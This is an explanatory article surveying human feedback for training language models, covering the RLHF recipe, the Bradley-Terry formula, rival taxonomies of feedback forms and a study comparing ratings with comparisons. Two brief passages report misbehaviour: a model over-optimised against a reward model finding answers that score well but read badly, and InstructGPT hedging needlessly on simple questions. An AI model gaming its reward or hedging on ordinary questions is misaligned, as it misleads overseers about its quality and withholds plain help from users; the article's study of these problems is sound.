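# Surveys of human feedback for training AI models: the forms of feedback and how it is collected

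## What is human feedback, and why is it mostly a choice between two answers?

Human feedback is any judgement, comment, edit or example that a person supplies and that developers use to train or steer an AI model. Today developers mainly use it for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a language model's answers, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. A judgement can be anything from a thumbs-up to a page of comments, but most often a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

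### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. During pretraining, it adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to predict each next word. This gives it wide knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replies with more story assignments. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but the failure is easy to understand, since one writing exercise often follows another on a web page.

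Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of text, while the user wants something done. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. Developers can't simply write what the user wants into the training goal. The paper's example is humour, because nobody has a formula for what is funny. So developers either show the model good answers to copy, or work out what people want from their judgements and train the model towards that.

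InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, took both routes, and its recipe became the standard one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to write example answers to prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote some themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, using about 13,000 of these prompts.

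The contractors then compared answers that the models had produced for about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, no person judged the answers. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model only estimates what people like, so a language model trained against it for too long can find answers that score well but read badly. To limit this, a penalty kept the language model from drifting far from its imitation-trained starting point.

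The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of these contractors had also produced the training data, so the result may have reflected a model trained to their own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations improved its answers, and training on comparisons improved them further.

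Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has sources as recent as July 2026, describes how the recipe has changed over several generations since. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024 that Lambert helped to build, replaced InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts for imitation with about a million examples, most of them machine-written. It then used about a million preference pairs and ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made this last kind of training the centre of the process and kept preference-based reward models for final refinement. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and code, then merge their skills into one model.

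Lambert acknowledges in his book that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and machine judgements used to train the latest models, and people dispute how much the human part still matters. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, he guessed from published recipes that developers now use few human-written demonstrations, that some human comparisons probably remain, and that reward models no longer supply the main signal for reinforcement learning.

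### One question, two answers

One invented example can illustrate all the forms of feedback. Someone asks a model, "How long do I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" Answer A is "Six minutes." Answer B is "Great question! Bring the water to the boil, lower the egg in gently, wait ten minutes, then cool it under the tap so that it peels easily." B is friendlier and otherwise more useful, but its cooking time is wrong, because ten minutes gives a hard yolk. For forms of feedback that need more than two answers, answer C is "It depends on how you like your eggs."

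The person who gives feedback is called a rater, though researchers also say annotator, labeller or crowdworker. Here is what a rater might do with the egg.

| Form of feedback | What the rater does | On the egg question |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers to the same prompt | A is better than B |
| Ranking | Puts three or more answers to the same prompt in order | A, then B, then C |
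| Rating | Marks a single answer, from thumbs up or down to a score on a scale, overall or quality by quality | B gets 3 out of 7; or 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity |
| Critique | Comments on an answer in writing | "Handy steps, but ten minutes gives a hard yolk." |
| Correction | Edits the model's answer | Changes "ten" to "six" in B and cuts "Great question!" |
| Demonstration | Writes an answer from scratch for the model to imitate | "Lower the egg into boiling water, take it out after six minutes and cool it under the tap." |

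Some papers on reinforcement learning use "critique" for a bare good-or-bad mark, which in the table's terms is a rating.

A model can give any of these kinds of feedback in place of a person, which is called AI feedback. A second model might read A and B and pick A, or write the comment about the hard yolk. This is now routine. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only judge for Tülu 3's preference data. It rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. Like InstructGPT's data, the result pairs a better answer with a worse one, but no person chose between them.

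### Turning choices into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a rater who prefers A to B has not supplied one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If a is the score of A and b the score of B, then

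P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is 0.69. So there is a 69% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give 69% again, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. For that reason Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

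To train the reward model, developers use the formula to find scores that fit the choices raters made. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave A a 69% chance, the loss is 0.37 when the rater picks A and 1.17 when the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and less expected choices move them further. A choice of A widens the gap between the scores with a force of 0.31, and a choice of B narrows it with a force of 0.69. If 100 raters saw the pair and 69 chose A, the two forces would cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap would settle at 0.8. InstructGPT's researchers used the same loss, averaged over all the pairs that a ranking yields.

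So the formula can recover the strength of a preference from votes that record only its direction, provided there are enough votes, which is rare. Because of cost, a single contractor judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons. The reward model's 69% is then an extrapolation from what raters chose on similar prompts, since nobody has collected and counted votes on the egg example.

Assuming one hidden score per answer also limits which preferences can be represented. If C has a score of −0.5, B beats C 71% of the time, and the formula then requires A to beat C 85% of the time. Real raters could prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its effort, and C to A for its politeness, and no three scores can represent that cycle. Chaudhari and colleagues list the existence of such a score among RLHF's assumptions and urge readers to ask whether it could be relaxed.

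### Why pairs won

Feedback is mostly a choice between two answers partly because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data. A rater who could never write a good sonnet may still know which of two is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model trained on demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

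Comparisons also don't require raters to agree on a scale. When rating the same answer, one person may give it 3 out of 7 and another 5. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes the usual problems with ratings: raters use the scale inconsistently, favor its middle, and are influenced by the order of the answers. With comparisons, raters may still disagree about which answer is better.

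Choices between two answers also fit an existing formula, by Bradley and Terry, which gives a loss function that any standard training program can minimise. Newer methods still use pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the language model directly on them, without a reward model. Other forms of feedback are easy to convert into pairs. A corrected answer can be treated as preferred to the original, and the highest-rated answer as preferred to a lower-rated one, which is how some widely used data sets were made.

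This last reason probably matters more than low cost. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raters marked their preference on an eight-step scale, from much better to much worse. Lambert notes that the researchers still reduced these marks to a plain better-or-worse before they trained the reward model. They had already paid for the more detailed ratings, which suggests that the limit came from the training method rather than the cost.

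The use of comparisons is also partly inherited from earlier research. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring a machine's goal from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours a person prefers. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and OpenAI's work on language models grew out of that research. Chaudhari and colleagues complain that later research has mostly refined those early design choices and seldom questioned them.

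In the egg example, "A is better than B" doesn't record how much better A is, or why. A could have won because six minutes is right, because it is short, or because it doesn't open with "Great question!", and the reward model has to infer which. If it infers brevity, it will also reward curt answers to questions that need long ones. The comparison also doesn't show how to fix B, which needs one word changed. And because a comparison is only relative, the winner may still be wrong. B, for example, would have deserved to win against an answer that said fifteen minutes.

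InstructGPT may show the harm in collecting raters' preferences without their reasons. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging itself, but they did not test this. They also wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way" to give a model a training signal, and suggested that raters could edit answers or write critiques.

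Pairwise comparison is still the default more than four years later. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical review from October, presents pairwise choices under Bradley and Terry's formula as the common way to model preference data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists reliance on binary comparisons as a known limitation of RLHF.

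### The surveys

Survey papers describe what else researchers have tried. A survey gathers the studies on a subject, sorts them under common headings and points out gaps. Most surveys report few experiments of their own. Their value is in how they organize existing studies, and newcomers tend to adopt a survey's headings along with its facts.

The December 2023 survey by Kaufmann and colleagues covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in general, focusing more on robots and games than on language models. It continues from a 2017 review by Wirth and colleagues. Also in 2023, Fernandes and colleagues reviewed human feedback in text generation, and Casper and colleagues reviewed the problems of RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered*, from April 2024, critically analyses RLHF for language models and reviews the literature. Jiang and colleagues surveyed preference learning in the same year.

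Reviews of training methods multiplied in 2025, covering reward signals (Wu, *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*), optimisation algorithms (Liu and colleagues), reward design (Ji and colleagues) and scaling up the training that follows pretraining (Lai and colleagues). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) covers the mathematics and algorithms. Of these works, only *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 preprint not yet peer reviewed, is organised around the feedback itself.

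## How do surveys classify the forms of feedback?

Some reviewers classify feedback by format, as a rating, a ranking or a written comment. Others describe each piece of feedback by several attributes at once, such as how many answers the rater judged and whether anyone asked for the judgement. Reviewers of language models have mostly used formats, while those whose reviews include robots and games have used attributes. Reviewers have proposed five schemes since 2023, and these disagree on where to put even common feedback such as an edited answer.

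### Sorting by format

*Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), published before InstructGPT, reviews language systems that learn from people, such as text classifiers, translation programs and chatbots. It distinguishes four types of feedback. Binary feedback takes one of two opposite values, such as "like" and "dislike". Scaled feedback is a rating, for example out of five. Natural language feedback is whatever the user types. Counterfactual examples include questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool a question-answering system.

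The 2021 list has no separate category for choices between two answers, which are now the dominant form of feedback. Wang and colleagues covered a 2020 study in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser by RLHF on people's choices between pairs of summaries, but classified it as scaled feedback.

Two years later, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, gave this kind of sorting a mathematical definition. For them, human feedback is a function h that takes an input x and one or more outputs y and returns a piece of feedback f:

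h(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = f

The format of the feedback f depends on what values f can take. If the rater judges an answer good or bad, f is 0 or 1. If the rater ranks n answers, f is one of n! possible orders (24 for four answers). If the rater scores an answer on several qualities, f is a list of numbers. The feedback can also be a sentence.

Fernandes and colleagues concede that this definition is a simplification, because two people can give opposite feedback on the same answer, but a function returns only one value. Taken literally, the definition also excludes demonstrations, since a person who writes an answer from scratch has no output to judge.

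Surveys sort research by the format of the feedback, its objective, when developers use it and how they model it. The objective is usually to make a model more helpful or less harmful. Developers can use feedback during training, or later to steer the model while it generates an answer. They can use people's judgements directly or, because that is expensive, use a substitute such as a reward model.

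Fernandes and colleagues classify feedback formats as numerical, ranking, natural language or "others". In one of their examples, a program has to translate a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese", and it produces "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A score of 0.7 doesn't show that the translation reversed the meaning. A method that professional translators use would mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A post-edit, the survey's term for a correction, would replace the wrong words. Error marking and post-edits both fall under "others", along with ratings of separate qualities. According to the survey, simple formats are easier to collect and train on but carry less information.

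Chaudhari and colleagues use similar headings in their 2024 review (published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025): rating, ranking, language and miscellaneous. They cover the types of feedback in one subsection and focus mainly on the reward model.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 preprint, mainly divides feedback into ordinal, cardinal and linguistic. Ordinal feedback only puts answers in order. A rater may choose between two answers or rank several, and the ranking may be partial, such as picking the best few or sorting answers into tiers. Cardinal feedback measures how good an answer is, with either one score for the whole answer or a score for each quality. Linguistic feedback uses words. It is prescriptive if it supplies better text, such as an edit or a demonstration, and descriptive if it comments on the answer without changing it.

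Three further dimensions cut across these forms:

- **Source** records where the feedback came from: a person's deliberate judgement, a person's behaviour, another model, or an automatic check such as a software test.
- **Granularity** records whether the feedback covers the finished answer or the steps towards it.
- **Interaction structure** records whether it covers a single turn or a longer exchange, including the actions a model takes with software tools.

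The source dimension does useful work, since it separates InstructGPT's comparisons from Tülu 3's machine-judged pairs, which have the same form.

The preprint's researchers built on earlier surveys, then searched by keyword, followed citations and used AI search tools, checking each work by hand before including it. They gave priority to top conferences and journals, well-established institutions and highly cited preprints. This is a reasonable way to describe standard practice, but it is less suited to finding neglected forms of feedback, because work on unpopular forms probably attracts fewer citations. The preprint reports that few public data sets keep rankings of more than two answers. That scarcity may be real, but the search would also have tended to miss the exceptions.

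### Sorting by attributes

Research on robots and games deals with behaviour that unfolds over time. Someone watching a robot clean a room can judge one movement, a few seconds or the whole job. They can also stop the robot halfway, push its arm onto a better path, or react with a facial expression such as a wince. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually judges a finished text with a couple of buttons. A classification that covers robots therefore has to record details that one for chatbots can take for granted, such as how much of the behaviour is being judged.

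Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback by six attributes. Arity is the number of instances of behaviour the person judges together. Involvement is whether the person only observes the behaviour, actively produces it, or shares in producing it (co-generation). Granularity is whether the feedback covers a single step, a segment or a whole episode. Abstraction is whether the feedback is on a raw instance or on some feature of it. Explicitness is whether the person is communicating in order to give feedback. Intent can be evaluative, instructive, descriptive or "literal", which means the feedback is a by-product of the person pursuing some goal of their own.

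They use these attributes to define eleven classes. Each of the seven primary classes can train a reward model alone. The two supplementary classes can only add to a primary class. The two representation-focused classes help a model learn which features of behaviour matter before it learns what to reward. "Any" in the table means the attribute can vary within the class.

| Group | Class | Granularity | Involvement | Arity | Abstraction | Intent | Explicitness |
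|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Critique (usually a bare good-or-bad mark) | Any | Observed | One | Any | Evaluative | Explicit |
| Primary | Comparisons | Any | Observed | Two or more | Any | Evaluative | Explicit |
| Primary | Inter-temporal (judges different moments of one recording) | Segment | Observed | One | Any | Evaluative | Explicit |
| Primary | Proxy rewards (a rough or partial scoring rule) | Episode | Observed | Any | Feature | Descriptive | Explicit |
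| Primary | Social behaviour (faces, gestures) | Segment | Observed | One | Instance | Literal | Implicit |
| Primary | Improvements (corrections, interventions) | Episode | Co-generative | One | Instance | Any | Any |
| Primary | Natural language | Any | Observed | One | Any | Descriptive | Explicit |
| Supplementary | Emergency stops | Episode | Observed | One | Instance | Literal | Implicit |
| Supplementary | Importance (points out what mattered) | Any | Observed | Any | Any | Descriptive | Explicit |
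| Representation-focused | Feature traces (show one feature rising or falling) | Segment | Active | One | Instance | Descriptive | Explicit |
| Representation-focused | Similarity queries (which of two is more like a third) | Any | Observed | Three | Any | Descriptive | Explicit |

The attributes don't always distinguish the classes. A critique of a segment has the same six values as inter-temporal feedback, and all natural language feedback also fits the row for importance. Natural language is a separate class because the person uses words, but no attribute records the medium. The table also lists the intent of natural language only as descriptive, although Kaufmann and colleagues write that people can use it to express preferences and suggest concrete changes.

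The table leaves out demonstrations because the survey covers feedback that people give interactively while a system learns. Kaufmann and colleagues treat demonstrations as "initializations", a starting point that other feedback then refines. They also limit the survey to methods in which a reward model learned from people is the only source of information about the goal and training doesn't have to wait for the person. They concentrate on work after 2017.

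*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025) also classifies feedback by attributes. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted their attributes from a 2023 paper by Metz and others, so agreement between the two schemes isn't independent support for either. Metz and colleagues describe feedback by nine dimensions, using a text generator and a household robot as running examples.

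| Dimension | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the person is trying to do | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or no intention |
| Expression | Whether the person gives the feedback deliberately | Explicit or implicit |
| Engagement | Whether the system asked for it | Reactive (asked) or proactive (unasked) |
| Target relation | Whether it contrasts one behaviour with another | Absolute or relative |
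| Content level | What it concerns | A particular instance, a feature, or the circumstances of the judgement ("meta-level") |
| Target actuality | Whether the person has observed the behaviour | Observed or hypothetical |
| Temporal granularity | How much behaviour it covers | A state, a segment, an episode or the entire behaviour |
| Choice set size | How many values the person can choose from | Binary, discrete or infinite |
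| Exclusivity | Whether it is the only source of feedback | Single or mixed |

They relate these dimensions to five established types of feedback. Quantitative feedback scores one behaviour, comparative feedback ranks behaviours, and corrective feedback shows how to improve one. Demonstrative feedback shows the desired behaviour from the start. Descriptive feedback concerns features, such as a rule that a robot should never put books on the floor.

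Engagement is the most clearly useful dimension for chatbots, and the other four schemes have no equivalent. A paid rater marks every answer on a list, while a user clicks thumbs-down on only some answers, probably the ones that annoyed them. Metz and colleagues point out that such unprompted marks come from a different distribution than requested ones, and that developers should consider how often the user gives feedback. A thumbs-down from someone who clicks on everything means less than one from someone who rarely clicks. Where users can give feedback at any time, not clicking may also be informative, since it can mean that they were content.

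### Seven qualities of good feedback

Metz and colleagues also condense the literature's many criteria for good feedback into seven qualities, which they divide among the person, the interface and the model.

Feedback should be expressive and easy for the person giving it. Expressiveness is how well someone can convey what they mean, and developers can gauge it by asking users or by seeing which type of feedback they choose when offered several. Ease depends on the time and mental effort required. Developers can measure it with questionnaires, and rising response times are a sign of fatigue.

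The interface should collect feedback that is definite and independent of context. Feedback is definite when the uncertainty of its measurement is known, for instance because raters can say that they are unsure. It is independent of context when its meaning doesn't shift with the rater's background, the design of the buttons or the model's current skill. The model's skill matters because people adapt their feedback to the behaviour they have been seeing, so the same answer might get a better mark early in training than later on.

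For the model, feedback should be precise, unbiased and informative. Precise feedback stays the same when someone asks for it again. Unbiased feedback has no systematic error, such as people's tendency to give more praise than blame or to favour long answers. Informative feedback adds information the reward model doesn't already have.

Precise feedback can still be biased. If raters comparing the boiled-egg answers choose B every time because it is longer and friendlier, their feedback is perfectly precise but rewards the wrong cooking time. Asking the same raters again would not reveal the bias. To detect it, developers would need a reference set of answers whose quality they already knew, which Metz and colleagues recommend.

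There are also trade-offs between the qualities. A thumbs-down, for example, is easy to give but provides little information. Mixing several kinds of feedback can offset the bias of each one, but the kinds may conflict, so developers need more samples. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent type, because the rater chooses among a few fixed options, and demonstrations to vary most, because the person chooses from a vast number of possible answers. The seven qualities are a good list of things to measure in a pilot study, but the list doesn't show which form is best for a given task.

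### Three pieces of feedback under five schemes

Thumbs-downs, edited answers and written comments are all common forms of feedback in work on chatbots. The comment "the argument lacks evidence" is the 2026 preprint's example of descriptive feedback. The entry for an edited answer under Chaudhari and colleagues is based only on the names of their categories.

| Scheme | Thumbs-down | Edited answer | "The argument lacks evidence" |
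|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap* | Numerical, with only two values | Others (post-edit) | Natural language |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Rating | Language or miscellaneous | Language |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Critique: evaluative, one instance | Improvement: one instance, usually instructive | Natural language: descriptive and explicit |
| Metz and colleagues | Quantitative: evaluative, absolute, binary | Corrective: instructive and relative | Descriptive or evaluative; usually implicit |
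| *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* | Cardinal (a single rating) | Linguistic, prescriptive | Linguistic, descriptive |

The thumbs-down is the easiest form of feedback to classify, but its name causes confusion. Kaufmann and colleagues call it a critique, and Metz and colleagues also use that word for a binary mark or a score. In the 2026 preprint, as in most work on language models, a critique is a written assessment. A developer who looks for research on critiques will therefore find both robots that learn from good-or-bad marks and chatbots that learn from paragraphs of comment. The two have little in common except that someone judged a single piece of behaviour.

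The schemes differ most in how they classify an edited answer. The preprint counts it as language because its content is text, and Metz and colleagues count it as an instruction. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as feedback on a single instance, but say it could equally be a comparison between the original and the improved version. Metz and colleagues' definitions also allow both readings. Their formula for instruction gives the person's own version a positive value, as an example worth copying, whereas their formula for relative feedback records only which version is better.

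This affects what developers keep, because they can later turn the edit that changed "ten" to "six" in the egg answer into a comparison, but they can't recover the edit from the comparison label alone if they have thrown away the two texts.

Surveys disagree about whether a typed comment is explicit or implicit feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues call natural language explicit because the person is writing in order to give feedback. Metz and colleagues also define explicit feedback as something a person gives deliberately, yet they list natural language as implicit. In their formula, a button press can go straight to the reward model, but a sentence needs another program to interpret it, and they count any feedback that needs interpreting as implicit. The distinction therefore covers two separate questions, whether the person meant to give feedback and whether a machine can use it as it stands,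 and a typed comment meets only the first condition.

That interpreting step can also discard the information that made the comment worth collecting. Metz and colleagues mention one simple method, a sentiment classifier, which is a program that reduces a sentence to −1, 0 or +1. "The argument lacks evidence" is then recorded the same way as a thumbs-down, and the point about evidence is lost. In the function that Fernandes and colleagues define, by contrast, the result can be the sentence itself.

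"Descriptive" also has several meanings that readers could easily confuse. In the preprint it covers any comment on an answer. Metz and colleagues reserve it for supplementary information such as rules, constraints and subgoals, and Kaufmann and colleagues associate it with describing the task as a whole.

### Are the nine dimensions exhaustive and orthogonal?

Metz and colleagues call their categorisation exhaustive, meaning that every paper they surveyed had to fit. They also required its dimensions to be orthogonal, meaning that significantly different approaches should end up in separate places. Both claims need checking against how they built the scheme.

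The researchers began by drawing the five types from 18 papers on natural language feedback. After adding 22 papers, they arrived at six dimensions. They then searched by keyword for work published from 2008 to 2024 and, with 141 papers collected, settled on nine dimensions. Four contributors did most of this work, with one open session for six experts. The scheme fits the surveyed papers because the researchers adjusted it until it fit them. That is a sensible way to build a classification, but the growth from six dimensions to nine suggests that new material could require a tenth. Their search phrases, such as "Human-Agent Interaction" and "Interactive Reinforcement Learning", would also tend to miss work on rating text that doesn't use this vocabulary.

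The scheme fits ordinary cases. InstructGPT's rankings were evaluative, explicit, reactive, relative and about observed instances. They covered whole answers, offered a discrete set of choices, and were the only feedback that the reward model learned from. But a user's deliberate grimace at an answer and a typed complaint can receive the same value on all nine dimensions, since both are unprompted, implicit evaluations of one observed answer with endless possible variations. These approaches are significantly different, and a developer would need different equipment to collect them. By its own test, the scheme should distinguish them, but it doesn't because, again, it has no dimension for the medium.

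Orthogonality usually has a stricter meaning, that the value on one dimension doesn't restrict the values on the others. The nine dimensions would then allow 4,608 combinations, but Metz and colleagues say that feedback without intention is implicit by definition, and this rule alone removes 576 of them. Corrections are also hard to classify. The scheme lists them as feedback on observed behaviour, but it also describes corrective feedback as requiring the person to imagine a hypothetical alternative. Both are true, because the original answer exists and the improved one didn't until the person wrote it, but the dimension allows only one value.

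Metz and colleagues checked the framework by building software based on it and interviewing experts. These checks can show that the framework is usable, but not that two readers would classify the same paper the same way. The dimensions work better as a checklist for designers than as a way to give every form of feedback a single fixed classification.

### What each scheme is good for

The 2026 preprint is the most useful for a developer who already has feedback, because it matches forms of data to the training methods that accept them. For example, a developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks can learn from it that a method called KTO can train a model on them without paired comparisons. *Bridging the Gap* is more useful for deciding whether to use feedback in training or while the model is answering. The headings of Chaudhari and colleagues are useful for finding research on one format,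 but they are too broad to guide a choice between formats.

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is more helpful before collection begins, because developers can use its attributes to consider what the available people can do. If raters can judge code but not write it, for example, developers can rule out the classes that require people to produce something. The survey's grouping also indicates that a log of emergency stops can't train a reward model alone. The survey cites two studies that can help with the choice. Jain and colleagues found in 2015 that people preferred re-ranking when an agent had many possible actions, and making small improvements when the task was complex. Sumers and colleagues found in 2023 that language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. These results suggest that the best form depends on the task, but they are too few to give a rule for chatbots.

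Metz and colleagues offer the most help with designing the screen that raters or users will see. Their classification requires a designer to decide whether to ask for feedback or wait for it, whether people can say they are unsure, and what else to record alongside the judgement.

The gap between the two traditions may matter less as language models take on longer tasks. The preprint already covers feedback on single tool calls and on whole sequences of actions, which resembles the robot researchers' division into steps and episodes. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their line between instance and feature blurs for text, because every word a model produces could count as an action. The robot schemes can also help classify feedback on language models. When a user halts a coding program halfway through a task, Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme has a class for it, the emergency stop. The schemes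 built on formats would have to record it as a bad rating, without recording when the user stopped the program.

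## Do ratings and longer rankings tell more than a choice between two answers?

Ratings and longer rankings can give more information than a choice between two answers because they have more than two possible results, as with a mark out of seven. But raters' inconsistency removes much of this advantage, and few experiments have compared the forms directly. How much of the extra information reaches the model depends on how consistently people judge and on whether the training method keeps the detail.

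### The most each form can tell

Information is measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judgement with n equally likely results gives log₂ n bits, and less if some results are more likely than others.

| Judgement | Possible results | Most it can carry | Answers to read | Bits per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 |
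| Thumbs up or down on one answer | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 bits | 4 | 1.1 |
| Rating of one answer out of seven | 7 | 2.8 bits | 1 | 2.8 |
| Rating of one answer on five qualities, each out of five | 3,125 | 11.6 bits | 1 | 11.6 |

A ranking of four answers orders six pairs, but it gives less information than six independent choices between two answers. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those fit a consistent order. For example, a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already shown that A goes above C.

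Noise makes human feedback carry much less information than its format allows. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% from early work on language models. If one answer really is better, and two raters each spot it with probability p and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% to 77% then means that each rater is right about 76% to 87% of the time. A comparison from such a rater carries about 0.2 to 0.4 bits, rather than the maximum of 1.

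Ratings also lose information when raters use only part of the scale: a rater who only gives 4, 5 or 6 out of seven can convey at most 1.6 bits per rating. Averages can mislead because raters use the scale differently. If two raters give A 4 and B 3, and a third gives A 1 and B 5, B has the higher average (3.7 against 3) even though most of the raters preferred A. Casper and colleagues warn that a ranking learned from such ratings can even be the reverse of the true one.

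Comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In the review's example, raters always value one kind of behaviour at 1. They value another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. Comparisons favour the first kind because it wins 60% of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average.

A ranking avoids the problem of scales, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that it takes the rater more mental effort. They also repeat a point from Ziegler and colleagues, that once someone has read a long prompt, judging a few more answers to it takes little extra effort. The choice of answers matters too. In a 2015 study by Jain and colleagues, the system learned much more when people picked the best of its top five suggestions than when they picked the best of a random set.

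### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Most surveys say that comparisons are easier to give than ratings. According to *Bridging the Gap*, reducing a complex text to one number is hard and ill-defined, and scores may fail to separate answers of similar quality. Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons reduce bias and inconsistency. But *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform for collecting feedback on reinforcement learning agents, says that rating one recording can be less demanding than comparing two. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that researchers assume comparisons are easier.

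Chaudhari and colleagues write that raters often disagree about ratings, and that comparisons do no better. They cite the same study for both claims. In it, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, set the two forms side by side. ("Bandit feedback" means that the system learns how good its own output was without seeing the right one.)

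The researchers took sentences from German TED talks and translated each into English with two systems. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in quality. Sixteen students, fluent in both languages, rated the 800 translations one at a time from "very bad" to "very good". Fourteen others chose between the two translations in each pair, or stated no preference. Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, to check whether their judgments were consistent.

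They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also trained one reward model on each form of feedback and used it to improve a translation system. They scored each reward model by correlating its predictions with the number of edits a translation needs to match a professional one. A good model gives high scores to translations that need few edits, so a more negative correlation is better. They scored the final translation system with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

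| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters, after dropping the inconsistent ones | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
| How easy raters found the task (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.69 |
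| Reward model's correlation with edits needed | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Translation system's BLEU score (27.0 before training) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and were more consistent when they repeated them, though the difference in consistency was not statistically significant with so few people. Agreement between raters was about equally poor for both. Ratings did let the researchers correct for a harsh or generous rater by rescaling that person's marks, which they could not do with comparisons.

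The reward model learned better from ratings than from comparisons. This advantage more likely comes from the form of the data and the way the model learns from it than from reliability, which is Kreutzer and colleagues' explanation. When they repeated the experiment with simulated judgements, computed from reference translations and free of human inconsistency, ratings still led by a similar margin, 28.2 BLEU against 27.8. Dropping the inconsistent raters raised agreement on ratings from 0.28 to 0.51, yet the translation system still scored 28.1. The ratings also supplied twice as many labelled items, 800 against 400.

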